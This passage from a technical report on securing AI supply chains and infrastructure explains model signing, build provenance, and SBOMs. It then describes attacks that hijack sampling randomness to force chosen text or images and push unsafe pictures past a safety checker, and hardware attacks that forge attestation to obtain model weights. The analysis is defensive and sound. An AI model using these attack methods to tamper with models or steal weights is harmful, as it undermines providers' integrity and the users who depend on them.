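1. The signer's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration.
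2. It writes the hashes into a single list, called a manifest.
3. The signer signs the manifest and publishes the signature with the model.
4. The user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected signer.

A successful check proves that the files have not changed since that signer approved them. It closes one gap in the G7's model hash, because the manifest covers the whole folder. It does not prove that the training data was clean, that the model behaves well, or that the server later loaded the files it had checked.

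NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalogue since 2025. On open hubs, where anyone can upload a model, a valid signature may show only that the same unknown person uploaded all the files, so users still have to decide which signers to trust.

### Sigstore and the problem of stolen keys

Traditional signing relies on a secret key that the publisher has to protect for years, and a thief who copies the key can sign anything. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, avoids keeping such a key:

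1. The person or automated process that wants to sign logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a newly made key and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The signer signs the file's hash and discards the secret key.
4. Sigstore records the event in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.

A user can then confirm which account or process signed the file and that the certificate was valid at the time. The publisher can also watch the log for signatures it did not make. An attacker who controls the account can still get a valid certificate.

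LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with this method on 15 November 2026, so there is no longer a long-lived signing key to steal. The change probably would not have stopped the October attack, in which LiteLLM's own release process built and signed the malicious version. Sigstore would have given that process a certificate as usual.

### Build provenance and SLSA

Build provenance shows how a file was made, which a signature alone does not. It is a signed record of the file's hash, the build system that produced it and the source code it started from. The main framework for provenance is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which has three levels for builds. The first requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each build and keep its signing keys out of reach of the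 code being built, so that a malicious build cannot forge its own record.

Provenance works best against attacks like the one in March. The attackers used a stolen token to upload packages from outside LiteLLM's normal process, so they could not have produced a genuine record of a normal build. PyPI notes that its version of these records, called attestations, lets users see when a release has bypassed the usual process. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, which supports these records, only after the attack, so a missing record would not have looked suspicious in March.

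In October the build system was genuine, but the attacker had pointed it at a malicious repository. A record that named this repository could have exposed the attack if users had compared it with the usual repository. However, SLSA's build levels do not require a complete list of what a build downloads, so a record could have named LiteLLM's official release system without mentioning the malicious repository.

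SLSA also has levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to review each change. The October attacker held the tokens of two engineers and could have used them to formally satisfy a rule like this. An approval device kept in an office is harder to steal remotely than a token, but Wang points out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the requirement for such a device.

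### Lock files and waiting periods

Two simpler measures would have protected many users from both releases. One is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package a program needs. The installer then refuses anything else, including a newer version. Without a lock file, each installation may bring in new code. PyPI estimated from the download rate during the March attack that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the official LiteLLM container image escaped that attack because its dependencies were fixed in advance.

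Developers sometimes mistake the output of the common command "pip freeze" for a lock file. It lists package names and versions but no hashes, so installing from it would not detect a swapped file.

The other measure is a waiting period. Installers such as uv and recent versions of pip can ignore any release less than, say, three days old. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM release in March after about two and a half hours. It took 3 hours and 42 minutes to block Telnyx, another package that attackers poisoned through the same Trivy compromise. A three-day wait would have avoided both.

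| Check | March release of LiteLLM | October release of LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Keeps the older, safe version | Keeps the older, safe version |
| Three-day waiting period | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Signature or build provenance | No record, but none expected then | Signature passes; provenance might show the wrong repository |
| Comparison with the public source code | Shows a difference | Should show a difference |
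| SBOM | Finds affected servers afterwards | Finds affected servers afterwards |

A three-day waiting period also delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception. During the delay, attackers can study the published fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. Because AI agents can now do this studying, LiteLLM releases fixes for its worst flaws privately first. Some update tools skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, which seems a sensible compromise.

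The method might also work less well if everyone used it. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, and some of them presumably noticed the malware because they had installed it. If nobody installed a package in its first three days, PyPI would depend more heavily on researchers who scan new releases.

### Stale lists, unread lists and trade secrets

CISA asks for a new SBOM with every build, and build systems can produce one automatically. Critics say that SBOMs go out of date almost at once, which is a fair complaint about lists that a supplier sends only once a year. Hosted services are harder because their software may change many times a day, and CISA accepts that so many SBOMs could overwhelm suppliers and customers. It suggests that customers fetch a snapshot through an automated connection when they need one. The provider of a hosted model would also have to record which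 software version was running at a given time. Otherwise, a customer investigating a strange answer from last week might look at the wrong list.

A program can search an SBOM of several thousand packages as soon as a warning appears, so SBOMs can be useful even if, as critics complain, nobody reads them. Speed matters because the October attacker was using stolen credentials within hours. A company that keeps its SBOMs in a folder and searches them by hand the following week gets little benefit. CISA expects SBOMs to help companies respond faster, but gives no measurements to support this.

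AI companies may also object that the lists reveal trade secrets. The G7's model and dataset clusters include the architecture, number of parameters, training methods and data sources, which the leading laboratories often keep confidential. CISA lets an SBOM's author withhold information, but the author must say that it is withheld rather than unknown. The recipient may then treat the SBOM as incomplete. A provider could also show the full list only to certain customers or an auditor.

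The infrastructure cluster should be easier to share because many serving stacks use the same public packages, whose names reveal little about how a company trained its model. A list of exact versions could help an attacker look for unpatched flaws, which is a reason to restrict access. But attackers can often identify a server's software by probing it, while honest customers usually have no way to inspect a hosted service.

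Adoption is uneven, and the data are incomplete. PyPI's review of 2025 reported that 17 percent of that year's uploads had attestations. There seems to be no public count of how many AI providers issue an SBOM that follows the G7 guidance, or of how many customers check model signatures before loading a file. Data are scarce partly because the G7 guidance is less than seven months old. But lock files have existed for years, and roughly half of LiteLLM's installations in March still took whatever version was newest.

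## Do any rules cover the random numbers a model draws?

No AI law, code or standard now in force deals specifically with the random numbers a model uses to produce its output. NIST wrote its detailed standards for random number generators mainly for cryptography. Following them would not stop the attack that researchers demonstrated on image models in 2026, because that attack replaces the code that supplies the random numbers. General rules on software integrity fit the problem better, but most don't apply yet or don't apply to the company running the model.

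### How a random number chooses a word

Suppose a text model must choose its next token from three candidates with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A common method gives each token a part of the range from 0 to 1 equal in size to its probability. The first token gets 0 to 0.70, the second 0.70 to 0.95, and the third 0.95 to 1. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose part contains it.

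An attacker who fixes the draw at 0.97 gets the third token every time. The model's probabilities stay correct, so checking them alone would reveal nothing wrong. But if the draws were random, the chance of picking the third token five times in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Anyone who compared the chosen tokens with their probabilities would soon become suspicious.

Settings that discard unlikely tokens limit what the attacker can do. If the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.90, it drops the third token and rescales the other two to about 0.74 and 0.26. A draw of 0.97 then picks the second token. With a limit of 0.99, the third token would stay available.

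Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, list Hugging Face's software among the programs that use this method. The inference engine vLLM uses a different one, the Gumbel-max trick. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t with the largest log p_t + g_t

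The random numbers g_t follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that makes the chance of picking each token exactly equal to the probability the model gave it. In the example, the third token is picked only if its random number exceeds the first token's by more than 2.64 and the second token's by more than 1.61. This method needs a random number for every token in the vocabulary, so Llama 3.1 needs about 128,000 numbers for each token of a reply.

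*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that controls the random numbers text models draw. The attack made GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produce exactly the planned text in 538 of 540 trials. In the two failures, a token was so unlikely that the range of random numbers that would select it was too narrow for the computer's number format to represent. The attack also worked in all 720 trials on four newer models that had extra training in following instructions or reasoning. Such training changes the token probabilities but not how the sampler draws from them.

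These success rates are less impressive than they look because the trials targeted only tokens with a non-negligible probability, and the attacking code could read the model's probabilities before setting each draw. Code with that much access could change the chosen token directly. The paper also lists vLLM as vulnerable, but the experiments used Hugging Face's software, and the attack would have to work differently against the Gumbel-max trick.

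### How an image model uses noise

An image model uses its random numbers as starting noise. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a common sampling method, often takes 50 steps to remove it. Each step computes a slightly cleaner picture:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c) + σ_t · ε_t

Here x_t is the noisy picture with t steps to go, and x̂₀ is the model's current estimate of the finished picture. The term ε_θ(x_t, t, c) is the model's estimate of the noise in x_t, given the weights θ and the prompt c. The α values follow a fixed schedule that sets the balance between picture and noise at each step. Only the last term adds fresh randomness, where ε_t is new noise and σ_t controls how much of it the software adds.

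A setting called η (eta) scales σ_t. When η is zero, σ_t is also zero, so the last term disappears and each step follows entirely from the one before. With the same number of steps and exact arithmetic, the finished picture depends only on the starting noise, the prompt and the weights.

### The DiffusionHijack attack

*DiffusionHijack* (You et al., May 2026) replaced the function that supplies the noise with one the researchers controlled. It tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and measured how similar the resulting pictures were, on a scale where 1.00 means identical. Each similarity score is an average over 100 trials, with ten prompts repeated ten times each.

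| Model | Hijacked noise | Normal noise | Noise from a quantum generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Adding fresh noise at each step did not help, because the attacker can control that noise too. The similarity on version 1.5 stayed at 1.00 with η at 0.2 and 0.5.

To get an exact picture, the attacker has to know the prompt in advance, and can then look for starting noise that gives a suitable picture with that prompt. A score of 1.00 should be expected when the noise, prompt and weights are all the same, and designers use this property every day to recreate pictures they like. The trials confirm that the property holds under attack, but they don't measure how hard it would be to get the altered code onto a company's server.

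The attack is much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the prompt. Fixing the noise alone gave similarities of 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for quantum noise. The 0.22 came at the prompt-strength setting used in the main trials, where two ordinary pictures from one prompt scored 0.18. Someone who asked for a cat would probably still get a cat, perhaps in a pose or layout the attacker influenced.

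You and colleagues also report that 98 to 100 percent of their unsafe pictures passed Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The checker examines the finished picture, so the noise cannot switch it off, and the attacker still has to find unsafe pictures that the checker misses. This part of the paper also mistakenly gives the cosine distance between the prompts and the pictures as 2.2 to 2.6, when the maximum possible is 2. The bypass experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on its results.

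### Does a quantum generator help?

*DiffusionHijack* proposes defending against the attack with a quantum random number generator (QRNG), a device that draws random numbers from a quantum physical process. Nobody can predict its output, even with unlimited computing power. The table shows that pictures made with quantum noise varied as much as normal ones, and You and colleagues conclude that the device completely neutralises the attack.

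The experiment does not support that conclusion. The defended system passed its noise directly to the image software, bypassing the function that the attack had replaced. Noise from an ordinary generator, passed in the same way, would also have bypassed the function. The experiment did not test ordinary noise this way, so the quantum origin of the numbers may have made no difference.

DiffusionHijack replaces code rather than predicting a generator's output, and an attacker who can replace one function can usually replace another, including the one that reads the quantum device. In their paper on text models, You and colleagues point out that a cryptographically secure PRNG (CSPRNG), whose output nobody can feasibly predict without knowing its secret state, doesn't stop this kind of attack, because a hijacked call returns the attacker's numbers however strong the algorithm is. They think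 a quantum card is safer because an attacker would have to tamper with the hardware or its driver. But the attacker could instead alter the program that passes the numbers to the model, without touching either.

In both experiments, the software read the quantum numbers from a file the researchers had prepared earlier, not live from the card. The 400-megabyte file held 50 million numbers. Anyone who could read it would know every future draw, and anyone who could overwrite it could choose them. Each picture used 16,384 numbers, so the file would last for about 3,000 pictures.

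### Would anyone notice?

You et al. call the DiffusionHijack attack "inherently undetectable", but they mainly considered checks on the model's weights, the prompts and the finished pictures. In their example, three runs with the same prompt gave three identical pictures of a cat. Many people click "generate" again when they dislike a picture, and they would notice if nothing changed. An attacker who interfered with only one chosen prompt would be harder to catch.

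Checks on the software would also work. An altered copy of PyTorch would not match the hash in a lock file. A separate malicious package could change PyTorch's functions in memory without altering its files, but the package would appear as an unexpected item in a complete list of installed software. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026), a related paper on text watermarks, accepts that code signing and similar checks can detect tampering after a package is built, but not a backdoor already present at that point.

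### What machine-learning software uses

*One RNG to Rule Them All*, a 2026 paper by Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi of Purdue University, surveyed 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries. One of them, PyTorch, uses the Mersenne Twister generator on CPUs and Philox on GPUs, neither of which is cryptographically secure. The paper on text models describes how an attacker could predict the Mersenne Twister after seeing 624 of its outputs, but this method would not work against a model that draws its numbers on a GPU, because that model would normally use Philox.

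The seeds vary even more than the generators:

- PyTorch usually takes its seed from the operating system, which collects unpredictable events such as the timing of keystrokes. On 32-bit Windows it uses the clock.
- Keras, a framework that runs on top of others, uses the same fixed text as its seed unless the user changes it.
- JAX, a framework from Google, requires users to supply a seed, which is good for repeatability but leaves security to them.

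A clock is a poor source of seeds because an attacker can often guess roughly when a program started. A ten-second window measured in microseconds contains only ten million possible seeds, all of which a computer can try quickly.

Only two of the 13, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offer a CSPRNG. Both are libraries for differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included. Opacus leaves its CSPRNG off by default because it is slower, and the add-on that provides it has had no update since 2021. Prabhu and colleagues found no framework that runs a full set of statistical tests on its generators.

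Differential privacy needs secret random numbers to protect confidentiality. Someone who learns the seed can recompute the noise, subtract it, and perhaps recover private training data. An attacker gains much less by predicting the random numbers a model uses to sample its output. An attacker who also had the prompt and the weights could work out which answer a user had received, but could not change it. The greater danger to sampling is tampering, which is a failure of integrity. Requiring every generator to be unpredictable would therefore protect private training data but do little to protect sampling.

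Prabhu and colleagues sort attacks by their target. An attacker can exploit an existing weakness or add one through the supply chain.

| Target | Existing weakness | Supply-chain attack | What can suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the seed | A seed that is fixed, clock-based, from a narrow range or chosen by the user | Changing the seed | Performance, privacy, fairness |
| Libraries the framework uses | An insecure seed or generator | Changing the seed or the generator | Performance, privacy, fairness, integrity, robustness |
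| The framework itself | An insecure seed or generator | Changing the seed, the generator or other functions | Performance, privacy, fairness, integrity, robustness |

DiffusionHijack would belong in the second or third row, depending on which package carried the altered code. Most of the attacks in the Purdue survey target training, for example by choosing which examples a model sees and in what order. They could also affect a generative model, but the damage would be in the weights before anyone typed a prompt.

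### RNGGuard and its costs

The Purdue team also built RNGGuard, a tool that scans a framework's source code for every function that relies on random numbers. When a program runs, it replaces insecure functions with safer ones, for example by taking a seed from the operating system. In a second mode, it also runs statistical tests on the numbers and warns the user if they depart from the expected pattern.

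RNGGuard's safer functions slow training much less than its tests do. Training a small image classifier for one pass through its data took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds with the safer functions and 132 seconds with the tests. With differential privacy, testing every number raised the time from 55 to 571 seconds. Testing only every tenth batch, in parallel with training, reduced this to 108 seconds.

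The added time could be much smaller for a finished model. Producing and testing 1,000 random numbers took between about 0.5 and 1.6 milliseconds, while Stable Diffusion takes 3 to 5 seconds to make a picture. This is only a rough comparison because Prabhu and colleagues did not measure image generation.

RNGGuard detected a deliberately altered function that returned numbers with the wrong distribution. It might not detect DiffusionHijack, because an attacker can choose fixed noise that has the right distribution. RNGGuard also works by replacing functions in a running program, as DiffusionHijack does, so malicious code that loaded later might replace them again. RNGGuard is better suited to correcting careless defaults than to stopping an attacker whose code is already running in the program.

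### An earlier attack on a safety check

Researchers had shown that altered random numbers could mislead a machine-learning system before anyone tried it on image generators. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, a way to measure how easily small changes to an input can fool a classifier. The method adds random noise to a picture thousands of times and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. It then calculates a radius R within which no change to the picture should alter the result:

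R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In this formula, σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and the shares are 0.90 and 0.10, the radius is about 0.32. If altered noise moved the shares to 0.99 and 0.01, the radius would rise to about 0.58, and the classifier would look almost twice as robust as it is.

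Dahiya and colleagues changed at most one bit in every 64 produced by the default random number generator in NumPy, a numerical library. For one picture, the calculated radius was 81 times too large. In the most effective version of the attack, the radius was more than double the true value for 18 percent of the pictures whose classification had not changed. The altered generator still passed NIST's statistical tests at their default settings.

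The attack targeted classifiers, and generative models don't normally use randomised smoothing when they answer requests. But the attack suggests that a company could run a safety test honestly and still get a false result because of a software library the test relies on.

### What NIST's random number standards cover

NIST's main standards for random numbers are the three parts of Special Publication 800-90. Part A specifies algorithms that turn a secret seed into random-looking bits. Part B covers entropy sources, the unpredictable processes, physical or otherwise, that supply the seed. Part C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how to combine the algorithms with entropy sources. NIST completed the series by publishing Part C in September 2025 and is planning a second revision of Part A.

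Part C defines security as the inability to tell a generator's output from ideal random bits. An attacker who can make 2ʷ guesses against a generator with a strength of s bits should identify the real one with a probability of no more than

1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε

where ε is at most 2⁻³². Against a 128-bit generator, even 2⁸⁰ guesses should improve on a coin toss by less than one in a billion. PyTorch's Philox makes no such promise. According to Dahiya and colleagues, its designers deliberately weakened the cipher inside it to make it faster.

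Barker and colleagues wrote Part C for developers who want NIST to validate their generators, the laboratories that test them, and the people who install them. Federal agencies generally have to use validated modules when they use cryptography to protect sensitive information, so a model server often contains a validated generator for its encryption keys. The sampler doesn't encrypt anything, so it doesn't have to be validated. Part C also mentions "non-cryptographic purposes", and private companies can follow it voluntarily, but no rule requires a model provider to use it for sampling.

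A provider that did so would be protected against prediction, but not against a hijack. Validated modules must check the integrity of their own code, which would help if an attacker altered the generator. The check does not cover the rest of the program, where an attacker could replace the generator's numbers.

### Why statistical tests are not enough

NIST's other well-known document on the subject, Special Publication 800-22, describes 15 statistical tests. One checks whether a sequence contains roughly as many ones as zeros, and others check for patterns that a random sequence should rarely contain.

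These tests cannot show whether anyone else knows the numbers. The digits of π pass most statistical tests for randomness, yet anyone can calculate them. Similarly, a good generator gives well-distributed output from any seed, including one that an attacker chose. A test for repetition would catch noise that never changed, but not a long sequence that the attacker could reproduce.

*A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010) warns that no set of tests can certify a generator for a particular use. NIST (2022) decided to revise the publication to reject the use of these tests for assessing cryptographic generators. Four years later, people still cite the tests for that purpose. A paper by You and colleagues, for example, presents their quantum card's success in the tests as a certification. It also suggests running the tests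 continuously to detect tampering, although an attacker's replacement numbers could pass them too.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG precedent

A generator can also meet an official standard and still be unsafe. In 2006 NIST's recommendations included an algorithm called Dual_EC_DRBG, although researchers had already raised doubts about its security. Anyone who knew a hidden mathematical relationship between the algorithm's two fixed constants could work out the generator's internal state from a short piece of output, then predict everything that followed. The security company RSA made the algorithm the default in one of its software libraries.

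In September 2013, documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the algorithm. According to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014), NIST dropped it from a draft in April 2014, leaving three approved algorithms. Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) call the removal one of the most significant changes in the final revision. The affair also led NIST to review how it develops cryptographic standards.

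Dual_EC_DRBG mainly threatened confidentiality, because someone who could predict its numbers could work out encryption keys. Checking hashes would not have revealed the flaw, since the software was exactly what its publisher had released. An AI rule that approved only one generator could spread a similar flaw to every provider. It would be safer to allow several published algorithms and to make them easy to replace.

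### Which rules would apply to a hijacked image model?

Suppose the design firm from the earlier example installs a poisoned package that replaces the noise generator in the firm's copy of Stable Diffusion. The firm assembled the system from free software for its own use.

| Rule | Would the firm have a duty? | Who else could have one? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | The provider of a model with systemic risk |
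| AI Act, Article 15 | No, because the use is not high-risk | The provider of a high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GPAI Code of Practice | No | A provider that signs the Code and keeps its weights private |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, because the firm only uses the software | A manufacturer that sells image software, mostly from December 2027 |
| G7 guidance on SBOMs for AI | No, because it is voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |

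None of these rules would require anyone to protect the firm's noise generator, because neither Article 55 nor the Code's security commitment covers Stable Diffusion.

For a provider of one of the largest models, the duty under Article 55 probably does include the sampler. But the Code's security measures do not mention random numbers, so a regulator would have to rely on the Article's general wording.

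The closest rule for high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, is Article 15 of the EU AI Act. An attacker who controlled the random numbers in such a program could favour one candidate whenever the model was undecided. Article 15 does not mention random numbers, so whether anyone checks the sampler that draws them will largely depend on the standards written to support the Article.

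The Cyber Resilience Act would cover more ordinary products, such as a finished image program that a software company sold to the design firm. The Act's integrity requirement would apply to the program's data as well as its code. The noise is data that the program processes, so the requirement arguably covers the random numbers themselves. The company would not have to use a particular generator.

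The Act's reporting rules already apply. If the company found out that it had shipped the poisoned package, it would probably have to report it as a severe incident, because the Act's definition includes incidents that introduce malicious code into a product.

The G7 guidance has no specific entry for the random number generator or the source of its seed. Two servers could therefore have identical SBOMs even if one takes its seeds from the operating system and the other uses the same seed every day.

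### Unpredictable or repeatable?

A strict rule requiring unpredictable numbers would conflict with some good reasons for repeating them. Designers reuse a seed when they want to change one detail of a picture. Researchers need seeds to repeat an experiment, and auditors can use them to check whether a server produced the answer it should have. Random numbers from a quantum source are harder to repeat, because running the physical process again won't reproduce them.

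A provider could record the quantum numbers, but the records would be large. The starting noise for one small picture is about 65 kilobytes, so a million pictures would need about 65 gigabytes. With a CSPRNG, the provider would need to record only the seed, which might be 32 bytes per picture, or 32 megabytes for a million. The numbers are unpredictable as long as the seed stays secret, and an auditor who has the seed can reproduce them. A quantum device could supply the seed, but a validated generator in an ordinary server would work just as well.

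Speed is a weak objection to using a CSPRNG for generation. Training can use random numbers constantly, but an image model may need only one batch to generate a picture. The Gumbel-max trick uses about half a megabyte of random data for each token Llama generates, but a modern processor can produce that much in a fraction of a millisecond.

Keeping seeds weakens confidentiality, because anyone who obtains the seed, the prompt and the weights can usually recreate a user's picture or answer, even after the user has deleted it. A provider would need to protect its seed records as carefully as the conversations and delete both on the same schedule.

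A recorded seed also does not prove that the draw was fair. A dishonest provider could try a thousand seeds, keep the one that gave the preferred answer, and record it truthfully. An auditor who repeated the calculation would get the same answer. To rule this out, the provider would have to fix the seed before seeing the prompt and be able to prove later that it had.

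## What do the rules ask of chips and firmware, and can the hardware deliver it?

The rules contain few provisions on chips and firmware, and most are optional. The EU Code lists confidential computing "as appropriate", and China's 2024 requirements state a preference for chips with secure boot. Current hardware supports both, so it can show which software a server started with and hide the weights from the cloud operator's software, often with a modest loss of speed. But this protection depends on secret keys inside the processor, and in 2025 researchers extracted such keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Other researchers have corrupted models in a graphics chip's memory while the models were running, when startup checks no longer help.

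### How a server proves what it is running

Suppose a model provider rents a server and wants to send it encrypted weights. Before releasing the decryption key, the provider needs evidence that nobody has altered the server's firmware or software. A chain of trust supplies this evidence, starting from the root of trust in the chip:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker stores a public key for checking firmware and a secret key that is unique to the chip.
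2. When the power comes on, code fixed in the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and refuses to load anything without a valid one. This is secure boot.
3. Each stage calculates a hash of the next stage before starting it, and adds the hash to a protected register. This is measured boot.
4. When the provider asks for evidence, the chip signs a report of these measurements. The report includes a random number chosen by the provider, so nobody can reuse an old one.
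5. The provider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
6. If everything matches, a key server sends the decryption key in a form that only this server can read.

In step 3, the register combines each new hash with the value already there:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Malicious software that loads late in the process cannot remove its own record, because it cannot feasibly find an input that returns the register to the expected value.

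Secure boot is easier to protect than attestation. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot stores no secrets on the device, so the chip only has to stop anyone from overwriting the public key. Attestation needs a private key that stays secret, and anyone who extracts that key can forge attestation reports.

The measurements can cover the operating system and the container as well as the firmware. An altered copy of PyTorch in the container would then change the report, and the key server would withhold the decryption key. But if the provider had unknowingly approved a container with a poisoned package, the expected measurements would include that package and the report would match them.

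Genuine hardware can also fail attestation. One repair to some NVIDIA Hopper chips permanently turns off faulty memory channels. NVIDIA warns that this repair changes the chips' measurements and can make attestation fail with certain driver versions. Providers therefore have to keep their lists of expected measurements up to date, or they will reject genuine hardware.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

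Attestation shows what a server loaded, and confidential computing protects the weights while the server uses them. Intel's version for server processors is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both run a customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory, and the cloud operator's software never holds the keys.

A graphics chip (GPU) is harder to protect because it exchanges data with the processor over a link that the operator can watch or alter. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The feature works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

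*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how an H100 starts in this mode. A security processor on the GPU first checks NVIDIA's signatures on the rest of the firmware. The GPU and the driver in the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret and derive the keys for the traffic between them from it. The GPU also closes off a protected region of its memory and signs an attestation report with a key derived from identities built into the silicon.

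Much of this is inference, because most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues studied patents and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip, but could not determine which of two security processors produces the attestation report. NVIDIA had named one in a talk and the other in its patents. Security is the same either way, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but a regulator examining the design from outside would face the same difficulty.

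The protection also has limits that its designers accept. It does not keep a server available, so an operator can still switch the machine off, and it does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside.

### What confidential computing costs

How much confidential computing reduces speed depends heavily on the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested NVIDIA's B200 chip with this protection on and off, on the same machine. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran similar tests on the newer B300.

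| Chip | Task and software | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Generating text, tuned software | 1–3% |
| B200 | Generating text, standard software | 30–40% |
| B200 | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| B300 | Generating text at full load, default settings | 13–27% |
| B300 | Generating text with one 27-billion-parameter model, one setting changed | About 9% |

The chips calculate at almost full speed in confidential mode. Nearly all the slowdown comes from communication, because each instruction the processor sends to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulation, a text generation step with about 181 instructions took 2.41 times as long as it did without protection when the instructions were sent one at a time, and 1.04 times as long when they were sent as one prepared batch.

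On the B300, the inference engine vLLM tries by default to copy data and calculate at the same time. The encrypted channel handles only one transfer at a time, so this adds work without the intended benefit. Turning the setting off raised the protected server's output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Yin and Wang put the remaining slowdown at about 1 percent, but they compare the protected server with an unprotected one that uses the same slower setting. An unprotected server with its best setting produced 4,522 tokens per second, so an operator who turned on protection would lose about 9 percent of throughput.

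*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in speed between running with and without confidential computing on the older H100, although the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

Both Blackwell studies come from companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's main figures are from single runs. Even so, the results would make it hard for a provider with recent NVIDIA chips to argue under the EU Code that confidential computing is inappropriate because it is too slow. The figures do not apply to Amazon's and Google's chips, which Claude also runs on.

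Large models need many chips, and the attestation report for a model spread over eight chips is less complete than the report for a model on one. On a B300 server, a customer can verify the processor and each GPU, but cannot yet verify the operator's software that decides how data travels between the GPUs. The chips encrypt that traffic, which should limit what a dishonest operator could learn.

### TEE.fail and the stolen attestation keys

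The most serious demonstrated attack on attestation is *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board that exposes the electrical signals, between a server and one of its memory modules. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

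The attack exploits a weakness in Intel's memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. The equipment could monitor only one memory channel, so the researchers changed the server's operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. Then they waited for Intel's attestation software to sign something.

Each signature uses a one-time secret number, k, which the software processes in small pieces by looking them up in a table. The researchers compiled a dictionary of the encrypted table entries, watched which entries the processor read, and so recovered k. In the standard signature scheme, a signature (r, s) on a message with hash z satisfies

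s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

where d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can rearrange the equation to get the key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

The researchers needed only one signature to obtain the key, which let them sign reports for machines that had no protection at all. Those reports would appear to come from a genuine, fully updated Intel processor.

They forged the processor's half of the evidence and presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. They then ran a program for using a language model. It had no protection but still passed NVIDIA's attestation. A key server that relied on the same evidence would have sent them the decryption key for a model's weights.

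The attack in TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. A customer who rents the server remotely has neither, but the operator has both, and a dishonest employee might too. Confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the operator and its employees. TEE.fail shows that it protects against the operator's software much better than against physical attacks.

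Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such attacks remain outside the scope of its protection and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers also attacked AMD's SEV-SNP, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

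### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

An attacker can also corrupt a model without physical access to the server. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electrical charge, and reading one row of bits repeatedly and very rapidly can disturb the charge in the next row enough to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This attack, called Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first successful Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, and flipped up to eight bits across four banks of memory.

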